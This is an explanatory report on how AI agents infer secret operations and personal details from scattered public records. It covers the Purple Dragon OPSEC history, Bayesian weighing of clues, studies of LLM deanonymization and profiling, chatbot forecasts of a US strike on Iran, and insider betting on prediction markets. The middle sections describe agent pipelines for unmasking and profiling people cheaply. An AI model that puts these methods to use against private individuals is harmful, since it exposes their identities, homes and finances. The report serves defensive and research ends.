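# Inferring secret operations from public data with AI, and how to protect against it

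## What the mosaic effect is and who has to deal with it

The mosaic effect occurs when several pieces of information, each harmless alone, reveal something sensitive once someone combines them. The term comes from intelligence work, but companies and private individuals face the same problem.

In an invented example, a small country's navy plans to retake the island of Vessa from an armed gang at dawn on 12 May. The harbor office at the main port posts a roster listing a pilot and two tugs for 2 a.m. that day. A military hospital requests extra blood deliveries from 12 to 14 May on its purchasing page. The civil aviation authority, as required, warns aircraft to keep clear of Vessa from 6 a.m. on the 12th. Each record looks routine on its own, since ships often leave at night, hospitals restock, and airspace closes for surveys and fireworks. But a reader who has all three records and looks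 up that Vessa is four hours' sail from the port can work out the place and hour of the operation and make a fair guess at its purpose.

Each of those records is a trace, meaning a public record that an activity leaves behind, such as a flight's track or a purchase's contract notice. The reader's conclusion is an inference, because the reader drew it from traces. In a leak, someone who knows the secret discloses it, and in a hack, someone breaks into a system that holds it, so an investigator can look for a person with access or signs of a break-in. In the Vessa case, the three offices did their jobs and the reader only read public records, so there is nobody to punish and no security flaw to fix. Unlike a stolen plan, though, an inference can be wrong, since the ships might be leaving for an exercise.

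Language models can also disclose secrets by repeating their training data, which people easily confuse with inference. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the security of AI models sold as online services, gives the definition by Carlini and colleagues, in which an attacker finds an input that makes the model output a piece of its training data word for word. One such attack made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the usual rate. This can only happen if the secret was in the training data. Nobody wrote the Vessa plan into a web page that a model learned from, so cleaning the training data would not protect it.

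The effect is far older than computers. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a case from Boston in April 1775. The British governor wanted to destroy the militia's stores at Concord. On 14 April he took his grenadiers and light infantry off regular duty, supposedly for drill. The next day the longboats of the British transports came ashore, and on the 18th a warship moved to the mouth of the Charles River. The townspeople noticed all of it, and people in Concord began carting the stores away well before the troops marched. George Washington later made the general point that "things of a seemingly trifling nature" can lead to valuable conclusions when joined to weightier ones. DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, still uses his remark in its security training.

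### Classified information, OSINT and OPSEC

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its release could damage national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. Only people who have a clearance and need the information for their work may see it. Officials normally classify a particular fact or document, but they may also classify a collection of unclassified items for what the items reveal together. The system covers only information the government controls, so the Vessa navy can classify its attack plan but not a civilian harbor's tug roster.

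Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence made from publicly or commercially available information to address a specific intelligence need. This is the official US definition, from *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, which the CIA issued with ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Commercially available information includes data that anyone can buy but nobody can find with a search engine, such as location records from data brokers, the companies that collect and resell information about people. CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT* notes that the strategy calls OSINT "the INT of first resort" ("INT" is trade shorthand for a branch of intelligence). Putting harmless pieces of information together is therefore a regular job in the United States, and presumably in the countries that watch it.

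Operations security, or OPSEC, is the defender's side of that job. It means finding and removing the signs by which an adversary could learn of a plan. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a US government primer by the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, gives the example of putting a lamp on a timer before going on vacation. It also quotes the presidential directive that made OPSEC a national program in 1988, which defines what to protect as "generally unclassified evidence of the planning and execution of sensitive government activities". The primer calls such evidence "indicators" and places the most accessible ones in support work: budgeting, logistics, maintenance, and administration. The hospital's blood order is one such indicator. Ordinary security programs guard the plan but often never look at the blood order, and OPSEC's five-step process is meant to close that gap.

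### Purple Dragon

OPSEC got its name and its method during the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less harm than planners had expected, with troops finding fewer dead and less wrecked equipment after B-52 raids. Meanwhile, analysts at NSA had noticed short, formulaic messages on a radio network that served Chinese forces in North Vietnam. On a hunch, they compared the messages with the schedule of Rolling Thunder, the campaign of fighter-bomber raids on the North, and found a near-perfect match for the northeast of the country. When the bombing paused from late December 1965 through January 1966, the messages paused too. The analysts estimated that alerts accompanied 80 to 90 percent of the missions. For the B-52 strikes, which were mostly against targets in South Vietnam, the figure in 1966 was 34 percent, with an average warning of eight and a half hours.

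When briefed, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, slammed a fist on the desk and shouted that "we've been penetrated". He was thinking of a leak. In NSA's reconstruction, other officers reasoned that the enemy was probably not breaking the best American ciphers and could not have enough spies to know of every operation beforehand, so American forces had to be giving themselves away. The Joint Chiefs authorized a study, under the cover name Purple Dragon, to test this idea.

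The survey ran from December 1966 to April 1967. Its teams resolved to "put ourselves in the position of the adversary" and to follow each operation from conception to completion, with special attention to details that looked too small to matter. One of their findings about the B-52s could serve as an example of the mosaic effect. Under international aviation rules, a bomber about to pass from one air traffic control center to another had to file a flight plan and reserve its altitude. The receiving center then published a notice to pilots with the route, the altitude and the times of entry and exit, and broadcast it to all the neighboring centers. This was meant to prevent collisions, but anyone listening could also learn that bombers were coming, and roughly when. The team also studied reconnaissance drones, whose flights were always preceded by encrypted messages between two air bases.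 By watching this traffic, without reading the messages, the team predicted eighteen of twenty-four missions.

After commanders changed their procedures, the share of B-52 strikes preceded by enemy alerts dropped sharply, to 5 percent in April 1967, with less than half an hour's warning on average. The drop covers only the two enemy stations that NSA had identified.

Purple Dragon is a less pure example of the mosaic effect than its reputation suggests. Documents and prisoners that American troops captured later showed that the enemy relied mainly on radio interception. Some 4,000 to 5,000 people in South Vietnam were listening to American and allied traffic, much of it unencrypted speech, and the enemy also had many spies. Aviation notices were a small part of its intelligence. But the enemy did predict some operations by simple inference. One captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel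 explained that supply movements, extra patrols and the arrival of new units were all signs of a coming ground operation, and that the time since the last operation in the area was a good predictor by itself.

The improvements were also mostly temporary. NSA describes a cycle in which the enemy lost one source and searched until it found another, and the surveyors then had to start again. Removing a set of traces once may therefore not be enough.

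### What models change

The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff wrote in 1990 that "in the past, many indicators were naturally protected by distance and time." Someone who wanted to read a harbor roster, for example, had to go to the harbor. The internet removed most of the distance, but someone still had to do the reading. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a public footprint as "written by many hands for many purposes", with nobody reading it as a whole. A language model can read all of it, or at least far more than any analyst has the patience for. This changes the cost and speed of the work, how many people can do it, and how easily they can join sources that have nothing in common.

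The clearest measurements of these changes come from research on identifying people, not on military operations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each profile cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours. The work required little expertise because the researchers used a commercially available model and just asked it to find the person behind a summary.

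A second experiment also joined unlike sources. Older re-identification methods needed orderly data, such as two tables of film ratings whose columns a program could line up, and they worked poorly on ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and required 99 percent of the proposed matches to be correct. Under that requirement, an adaptation of the older technique found 0.1 percent of the true pairs, while their own method, built on language models, found 45.1 percent. A tug roster, a blood order and an airspace notice similarly have no shared column and can be connected only by their meaning.

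The cost figures probably carry over well to secret operations, since searching, reading and comparing are the same chores whatever the subject. The success rates are less likely to carry over. As Lermen and colleagues point out, people who link their own accounts are easier to find than people who hide. A forum user also leaves years of comments, while an operation may leave a handful of traces over a few weeks. The agent knows that there is a real person to find, but someone looking for an operation does not know whether one exists. The agents lowered the cost of using signals that, according to the researchers, a skilled investigator would also have recognized.

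A low price also doesn't help if the public record lacks the evidence. Al Ameen wrote 128 questions about the private affairs of sixteen invented firms and had six systems, four of them language models, answer from the firms' public documents. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave a right answer, and guessing the most common answer would have earned most of each system's score. A confident paragraph about Vessa may also be a guess.

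### The four parties

Four parties have to deal with all this, and none of them sees the whole picture.

The owner of the secret, in the invented case the navy, knows what has to stay hidden. It can change its own habits but controls only some of the traces. It has to find out and then reduce what the public record already reveals. Large organizations do this unevenly. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), an audit of the US Department of Defense by Congress's watchdog agency, found that eight of the ten military bodies it examined had not assessed such threats across all the required areas of security. To illustrate the risk, the audit includes a hypothetical scenario in which someone combines press releases, news reports, social media posts and ship coordinates to project the route of an aircraft carrier.

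The publisher of traces is whoever releases the records. Here that means the harbor office, the hospital and the aviation authority, and in other cases it could be a satellite company or a betting market. Publishers usually have good reasons to publish. For example, the warning about Vessa keeps airliners out of a battle. Publishers often don't know that a secret exists, and the owner can hardly tell them, because asking them to take down the tug roster for 12 May would itself be a strong hint.

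The experience of Data.gov, the US government's catalog of public data, suggests why publishers worry about the mosaic effect but seldom act on it. Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014) reports that security agencies approached the site about six months after its launch in 2009. They feared that people might combine data sets to work out, for example, how often trucks moved between government locations. By 2014 the catalog had grown from 47 data sets to more than 90,000, and its director could recall only one occasion on which the site had asked an agency to take another look. The director concluded that the threat was probably not huge at the time. That may well have been right, but a person had to combine the data then. Another official at the same event said that most agencies had checked only their own data for personal details, without knowing how anyone could combine it with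 the rest.

The model developer is the company that trains a model and decides which requests the model will answer. The developer sees the questions but does not know the secret, and a question about tug rosters looks the same whether it comes from a shipping agent or from the gang on the island. The developer also loses control of a model once it publishes the parameters, because anyone can then run that model without the developer's safeguards.

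The government sets the rules for the other three. It decides what officials may withhold, what agencies and companies must publish, what data brokers may sell and what developers owe the public. It is rarely neutral, since it often owns the secret and publishes many of the traces. It is also constantly tempted to withhold too much, because almost any record could in principle be the missing piece of somebody's mosaic, and an official can always give that as a reason for withholding it.

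## How a model draws a conclusion from scattered records, and how often it is right

Almost any record could help someone infer a secret operation, but most records should barely change a careful reader's beliefs. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much each one should count. It also explains how three weak clues can add up to strong evidence, and how the same clues can mislead.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

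Bayes' rule, which applies to both people and programs, shows how evidence changes the odds that a hypothesis is true. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 2 percent chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how often such an event happens in general. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

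To return to the Vessa operation with invented numbers, suppose the navy has a 2 percent chance of launching an operation in any given week. In weeks with an operation, the harbor office lists night tugs 60 percent of the time, the hospital orders extra blood 40 percent of the time and the aviation authority closes airspace 50 percent of the time. In other weeks, each of these happens 10 percent of the time. The ratios between the two kinds of week are 6, 4 and 5. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each kind of week, so one sign doesn't change the chance of another.

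| What the reader has found | Odds of an operation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Night tugs (ratio 6) | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| Night tugs and blood order (ratio 4) | 24 to 49 | 33% |
| Night tugs, blood order and airspace closure (ratio 5) | 120 to 49 | 71% |

No single record would raise the reader's estimate above 11 percent, but together the records make the operation more likely than not. Which record seems decisive depends on what the reader already has. The airspace closure seems decisive here because it raises the chance from 33 to 71 percent, but it would have raised the chance only from 2 to 9 percent if the reader had found it first. Its likelihood ratio is 5 in both cases.

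Now suppose the port and the hospital both prepare, under a standing order, whenever naval ships move at night for any reason. The tugs and the blood then both show the same thing, that ships will move at night, so together they multiply the odds by only 6. The odds become 30 to 49, a 38 percent chance. A reader who still multiplies by 4 as well will wrongly conclude that the operation is more likely than not. The reader can't detect the mistake from the records, because the standing order appears in none of them.

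Exercises can mislead the reader even further. Suppose the traces are independent again, but the navy also holds exercises in 4 percent of weeks, and an exercise leaves the same traces as often as an operation does. In 10,000 weeks, all three traces would appear together in 24 operation weeks, 48 exercise weeks and about 9 quiet ones, so the chance of an operation is only 29 percent. Checking the traces one by one would not expose the problem, because each still has a respectable ratio (about 5, 3.6 and 4.3), and multiplying them would put the chance of an operation at 61 percent. The reader has to compare the operation with the best innocent explanation, not just with a quiet week.

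The base rate can matter more than any single record. If the navy launches such an operation about once in ten years, the chance in a given week is roughly 0.2 percent, and the three signs raise it to 19 percent. If the government has just given the gang an ultimatum, the starting chance may be 10 percent, and the same signs raise it to 93 percent. The ultimatum, which is in every newspaper, raises the odds slightly more than the airspace closure does.

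Watching more harbors also produces more false alarms. When there is neither an operation nor an exercise, the three signs coincide at a given harbor about once in a thousand weeks. A person who watches one harbor for a year will probably never see this, but an agent that watches a thousand harbors will see it about once a week, mostly in places where nobody is planning anything, and each case will look just like Vessa.

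The absence of an expected record is also evidence against an operation. If the reader finds the tugs and the blood order but checks the aviation notices and finds no closure, the chance of an operation falls from 33 percent to 21 percent, because half of all operations would have produced a closure. A report that lists only the records found will leave this evidence out.

### What an agent does at each stage

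A language model usually generates any probability in its answer as text, rather than carrying out this calculation. To work through scattered records, developers build an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as web search. The work consists of search, extraction, matching and weighing, and each stage can go wrong in its own way.

In the search stage, the agent writes queries, reads the results and uses them to write better queries. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds profiles of people this way, looking for gaps in the profile after each round and aiming the next queries at them. This is efficient, but a search aimed at a hypothesis mostly returns evidence for that hypothesis. An agent that looks for signs of an attack on Vessa will find the tug booking for 12 May. It will probably not fetch the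 previous year's rosters, which are needed to tell whether night tugs should get a ratio of 6 or 1.

Extraction turns each page into short statements of who, what, where and when, such as "two tugs and a pilot, main port, 2 a.m. on 12 May". Programs can also extract statements from pictures, as the Chinese company MizarVision does with satellite images. Chen and colleagues' agent keeps its statements in a list and adds, replaces or deletes entries as new pages confirm or contradict them. The agent seldom recovers details it drops at this stage. If the harbor office marked the roster as provisional and the statement leaves that out, the later stages will treat the booking as certain.

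Matching means deciding which statements concern the same thing. The aviation notice may identify Vessa only by its coordinates, and one office may write local time where another writes universal time. The agent must also recognize that a departure at 2 a.m. and a closure at 6 a.m. fit a four-hour voyage. In the LinkedIn matching test by Lermen and colleagues, which required 99 percent of matches to be correct, a search for similar texts alone found only 4.4 percent of the true pairs. Having models compare the most similar candidates and check the best one raised the share to 45.1 percent. Enlarging the pool of accounts reduced the share only modestly. At a looser standard of 90 percent correct, it fell from 68 to 55 percent as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

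The weighing stage corresponds to the odds calculation. Lermen and colleagues had the model give a confidence score for each match and accepted only the matches above a threshold. They could check how accurate the matches above each threshold were because they knew the right answer for nearly a thousand profiles. Somebody who studies a small navy may have only three or four past operations to check against. In most of the researchers' tests, every person had a matching account in the pool. They note that when few targets have a match, almost any guess is likely to be false. A better model doesn't remove this, because it is the same base-rate problem.

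### Four chatbots and the date of a war

In the best-known test of such reasoning on a real operation, The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT) for the exact day the United States would attack Iran, then pressed them to be more specific. It published the exercise on 25 February 2026. The United States and Israel struck on 28 February, the day Grok had named.

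| Chatbot | First answer | Answer after more prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No date; nobody could know it | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events to watch | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |

The chatbots had plenty of public news to draw on, and anyone who followed it could have narrowed the likely dates to a couple of weeks. On 19 February President Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which put the deadline between 1 and 6 March. Negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on 26 February. The United States was openly building up its forces in the region, had pulled some embassy staff and families out of Beirut, and had announced that its secretary of state would visit Israel on 28 February. But a senior American official had told Reuters that not all the forces would be in place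 until mid-March. ChatGPT's and Gemini's dates fall within Trump's deadline window, and Grok made its date conditional on the failure of the Geneva talks.

One correct date from four chatbots could have been luck. Suppose the attack was certain to come within a 14-day window and every day in it was equally likely. If four chatbots each name a different day, the chance that one of them is right by luck is 4 in 14, or 29 percent. Counting all their answers, the chatbots covered eight different days (28 February, 1 March and every day from 3 to 8 March), which raises the chance to 57 percent. Grok's own chance was 1 in 14, about 7 percent, but that figure understates the role of luck because people singled out Grok after it had been right. Grok's second run gave the same date, which adds little evidence because both runs drew on the same news.

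After the attack, The Jerusalem Post called Grok's answer a guess that matched. It cited a Reuters report in which an Israeli defense official described months of planning and a launch date fixed weeks ahead. If the report is accurate, the outcome of the Geneva talks did not determine the date, and Grok probably gave the wrong reason for the right date. The newspaper also pointed out that the answers became more specific as it pressed harder, although the situation had not become clearer. Claude first answered that any specific date would be made up, but eventually named a weekend. A user can usually get a precise answer by asking again, so precision is not a sign of good evidence.

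Predicting whether the United States would attack was much easier than predicting when. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five models news articles from up to 27 February and asked how likely direct American strikes on Iran were. The answers ranged from 75 to 90 percent, and the strikes came on 28 February. This result deserves less weight because the articles included a source who put the chance at 90 percent, so the models could have done well by repeating it. The material also seems to have included later news, because one model's answer to a question set on 28 February mentions the supreme leader whom Iran chose on 3 March.

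The same researchers asked 42 questions about the course of the war. They scored each answer by how close the stated probability came to the outcome. Perfect foresight would earn 1, and always answering 50 percent would earn 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on questions about oil, gas and shipping (0.79) and worse on the spread of the war and on political leadership (0.67 each). Secret operations depend on government decisions, which the models judged less well than the effects of a blocked strait.

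Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. From the same articles, GPT-5.4 gave a 75 percent chance of strikes and, in a separate answer, a 60 percent chance that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy to military action. A government may try one and then the other, but a reader who had weighed the evidence once would be unlikely to give both estimates. Li and colleagues put each question to the models separately, so the answers did not have to be consistent.

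### How well agents profile people

Research on inferring facts about people has far larger samples. Staab and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 by showing that language models could infer personal attributes, such as location and age, from ordinary online comments. Chen and colleagues reprint the standard example, a comment whose writer mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A hook turn is an unusual way of turning across traffic that Melbourne is known for, and the series first ran in the early 1990s, so the writer is probably in Melbourne and aged 45 to 50. The hook turn is a much stronger clue than night tugs or blood orders. Its likelihood ratio is very large because hardly anybody outside Melbourne would mention one on a daily commute.

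Agents have since been used to compile whole profiles, not just to guess attributes. Chen and colleagues recruited thirty researchers who had recently published at a computer science conference, gave their agent only each person's name and employer, and manually checked every fact it found. Human experts did the agent's task for comparison.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
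|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

A profile made with Gemini cost less than three dollars. The facts came from the web, not from the models' training data. The models the researchers tested without web access gave a handful of facts per person, and nearly all were false.

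An accuracy of 93 percent is high for a profile but less reassuring for reasoning that combines several facts. About 89 of the 96 facts were right and 7 were wrong, with nothing to show which were which. If a conclusion depends on three such facts and the errors are independent, all three will be right about 80 percent of the time. At GPT-4.1's 79 percent accuracy, all three will be right only about half the time. The human experts found far less, but a reader could rely on all of it.

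The researchers chose scientists partly because scientists leave unusually full and orderly public records. They therefore repeated the test on thirty volunteers of different ages and occupations. The agent found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them. One volunteer had posted about cafes near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From these posts the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute and the location of the family home, and roughly estimated the volunteer's income and wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of these inferences, none of which appeared in any single post.

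The success rate drops when people have some real anonymity. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on interviews with 33 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent named nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its success rate was 27 percent, against 67 percent for the Hacker News users who had linked their own accounts. It found fewer people but did not make many more mistakes, and most of its guesses were still right. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these counts are uncertain.

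### How well models forecast

To forecast an operation, a model needs a sensible starting probability before it considers any traces. In the Vessa example, the public ultimatum raised that probability from 2 to 10 percent. Forecasting tournaments test whether models can make such estimates from the news, and models have improved at this very quickly.

AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed them on ForecastBench, a continuing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent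 scores 0.25. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.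 A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so pooling more models did not by itself produce better forecasts.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, comes closer to the subject of secret operations. Its questions include "Will the US attack Iran?", according to Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the last round completed by then, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer round in late August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competitors, but had argued a year earlier that models could not match the best people on political questions. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human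 forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, which people made mostly alone and updated little. The Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness. Metaculus's results largely resolve this objection, because its professionals compete anew each season and the gap has closed there too.

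Good Judgment's other objections are more relevant to secret operations. It says that too few of the questions concern new geopolitical situations, and gives the example of a question about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions, which amounts to copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given and that, after a correction for the number of tests, none reliably did better. Superforecasters also failed to beat the price, so this weakness is not specific to AI. But anyone who needs a market price can only forecast events that somebody has already thought to ask about.

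AI systems now appear to forecast public questions about as well as the best people do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems, but that it is still unclear how far this success extends to less traditional questions. The tournament scores combine questions on politics, sport, weather and finance. Of the results above, only the 0.72 from Li and colleagues concerns a geopolitical crisis alone. It comes from models of early 2026 and is measured on a different scale, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

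### What carries over to military secrets

The ability to find and join scattered records should carry over almost unchanged, as should the low cost. Forecasting skill also carries over, as long as the public already suspects something. In the Iran crisis, for example, the threat, the deadline and the buildup were all in the news, and only the decision and the date were secret. If a government prepares an operation that nobody is discussing, a forecaster has no question to answer and no market price to copy. The agent must first come up with the hypothesis, which the forecasting tournaments do not test.

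The success rates carry over less well, because they depend heavily on the number of traces. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across Reddit communities by their film discussions. The method found 3 percent of the true matches among people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 percent among those who had mentioned ten or more. (At least 90 percent of the proposed matches had to be correct in both cases.) An operation that leaves three or four records is closer to the people with one film. The studies also do not separate the leakage rate, the share of sensitive questions that the public record answers, from reading accuracy, the share of those answerable questions that the reader gets right. When the agent missed somebody, the evidence may have been missing or the agent may have overlooked it.

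Facts about people also change less often than military plans. Someone's employer and home town are usually the same next week, and an agent can check them against another page. But if a commander postpones a landing because of fog, an inference that was right on Monday is wrong on Tuesday. Commanders may also deceive, whereas nobody in the profiling studies was planting false records. The Vessa navy could order blood it does not need or close the airspace over a different island, and once it started doing so, both signs would have much lower likelihood ratios.

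Research on AI for open-source intelligence has done little to fill this gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had tested the agents only under benign conditions, with no opponent trying to fool them. More than twenty of the studies named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. It reported a rate of 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce. The field has no shared benchmark, and few studies deal with verification.

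A test's format can also make a model look more capable than it is. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two studies of cybersecurity work. In one, GPT-4o scored 91 percent on multiple-choice questions where human experts averaged 72 percent. In the other, models had to sort, investigate and write up raw reports as working analysts do, and none did acceptably on complex attackers. Newer models would surely do better on both. Inferring an operation from traces is much more like the analyst's task than the exam, so exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model can do it.

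The owner of a secret should take little comfort from this, because an adversary doesn't need to be right most of the time. Suppose the gang on Vessa loses 1 unit by staying up all night for nothing and 10 units if the navy surprises it. It should post extra guards whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. In the example without exercises, the night tugs alone bring the chance to 11 percent. The gang could therefore act on the tug roster, while a newspaper that wanted to report the coming attack or a government deciding whether to evacuate its citizens would need far better evidence.

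## Trading records as a sign of a coming operation

Someone who bets on an operation may know about it in advance, unlike the offices that published the Vessa records, which didn't know about the attack. Since 2025, bettors have won large sums on American strikes on Iran and on the American raid in Venezuela, in some cases by betting only hours beforehand.

An insider who knows of an operation and bets on it leaks the secret, even without telling anyone. An outsider may place the same bet after inferring the operation from news and flight records. Anyone who later infers the operation from the trading records usually doesn't know whether an insider or an outsider placed the bet.

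### How a bet becomes public

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. Suppose a site sells contracts on "Will troops land on Vessa by 15 May?" at 10 cents each. Someone who spends $1,000 gets 10,000 contracts, which pay $10,000 if troops land, a profit of $9,000.

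A buyer in a hurry soon runs out of people willing to sell at 10 cents and has to offer 15, then 20, so a large, sudden purchase moves the price. Anyone watching can see that somebody has become confident. A patient trader avoids this by buying slowly, but an insider who knows that the ships leave tonight doesn't have time to do that.

Polymarket, which calls itself the world's largest prediction market, settles trades on its international platform on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Each trader uses a wallet, an account that appears in the ledger as a string of characters, without the trader's name. Anyone can look up everything a wallet has bought, when, and at what price. On a stock exchange, the public can see prices and volumes but not each account's history.

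Prediction markets have also become more precise, often letting people bet on the exact day of an event. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Contracts for a specific day cost 10 cents on average, against 43 cents for periods longer than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would have earned about $9,000 on a specific day and $1,325 on a longer period. Insiders therefore earn more by betting on a specific day, and other people can learn more from those bets because they show which day the insider expects.

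### Half of the long shots won

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective is a nonprofit group of academics and investigators who study illicit finance and campaign for reforms. For its April 2026 study, it examined all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It found 66,425 long shots, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500, placed by one wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are fair, at most 35 percent of these bets should win, and usually far fewer.

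| Type of market | Share of long shots that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What politicians will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defense | 51.8% |

The military figure is well above what it could be if the prices were accurate, so these markets underestimated the chances of many events that then happened. Insider betting may explain this, but markets can also be wrong about something that no insider knows. The researchers note that Polymarket's prices underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election, and many long shots on his victory paid off.

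The bets are also not all independent. Before the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, Polymarket had separate markets on whether the United States would strike by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday. Bettors placed 19 long-shot bets on "yes" across these three markets, and all 19 won when the United States attacked on Saturday evening. If a few surprising attacks account for many of the winning military bets, the 52 percent is based on far less evidence than it appears to be.

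The researchers therefore checked whether the success was concentrated in a few wallets. In markets on elections and approval ratings, where millions of people decide the outcome and insiders are rare, 11 percent of the wallets that bet on long shots won at least 90 percent of those bets. In markets where an institution such as an army, a government or a central bank decides the outcome, 18 percent did. If the elections are a fair baseline, luck and skill would explain about 11 of every 18 near-perfect wallets in the institutional markets, but not the other seven. The difference is real, but a near-perfect record is still weak evidence that any particular wallet's owner had inside information.

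The group also tested the timing of bets. In five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones. Part of this pattern would appear even without insiders, because a market closes early when the event happens. For example, if the Vessa market is set to run for 30 days and someone bets on day 9 that troops will land, a landing on day 10 makes that a winning bet placed one day before the close. If the troops never land, the same bet loses and counts as placed three weeks before the close. Winning bets therefore cluster near the close. This probably doesn't explain why they outnumber losing ones, but it makes the timing weaker evidence of insider trading.

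### The wallets that almost never lose

In its second study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), published in August, the group tried to identify likely insiders. The study covers 78,496 long shots by 12,355 wallets, in markets settled up to 5 May 2026. The researchers sorted the wallets into 3,278 "whales", which bet large sums in many markets, 760 bots, which are at least partly automated, 7,761 "small fish" and 556 "Orcas", the suspected insiders. According to *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations* (Nieberg, 2026), wallets counted as Orcas if they bet in fewer than 100 markets and on no more than two topics, and won over 75 percent of their long shots.

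Of the Orcas, 152 were active in military markets. They staked about $2 million on military long shots, won 97.2 percent of the time and made $8 million, an average of over $52,500 each.

The 97.2 percent win rate mostly follows from how the researchers chose the wallets, which was to select those that won more than 75 percent of their long shots. A wallet with three long shots or fewer can pass that test only by winning every one, since two out of three is 67 percent. If 4,000 of the 12,355 wallets had each placed a single long shot, then at the overall success rate of 14 percent, luck alone would have given about 560 of them a perfect record, roughly as many as there are Orcas. In military markets, where half of all long shots won, a wallet with one long shot had about an even chance of a perfect record. The win rate therefore adds little to what the April study had already found.

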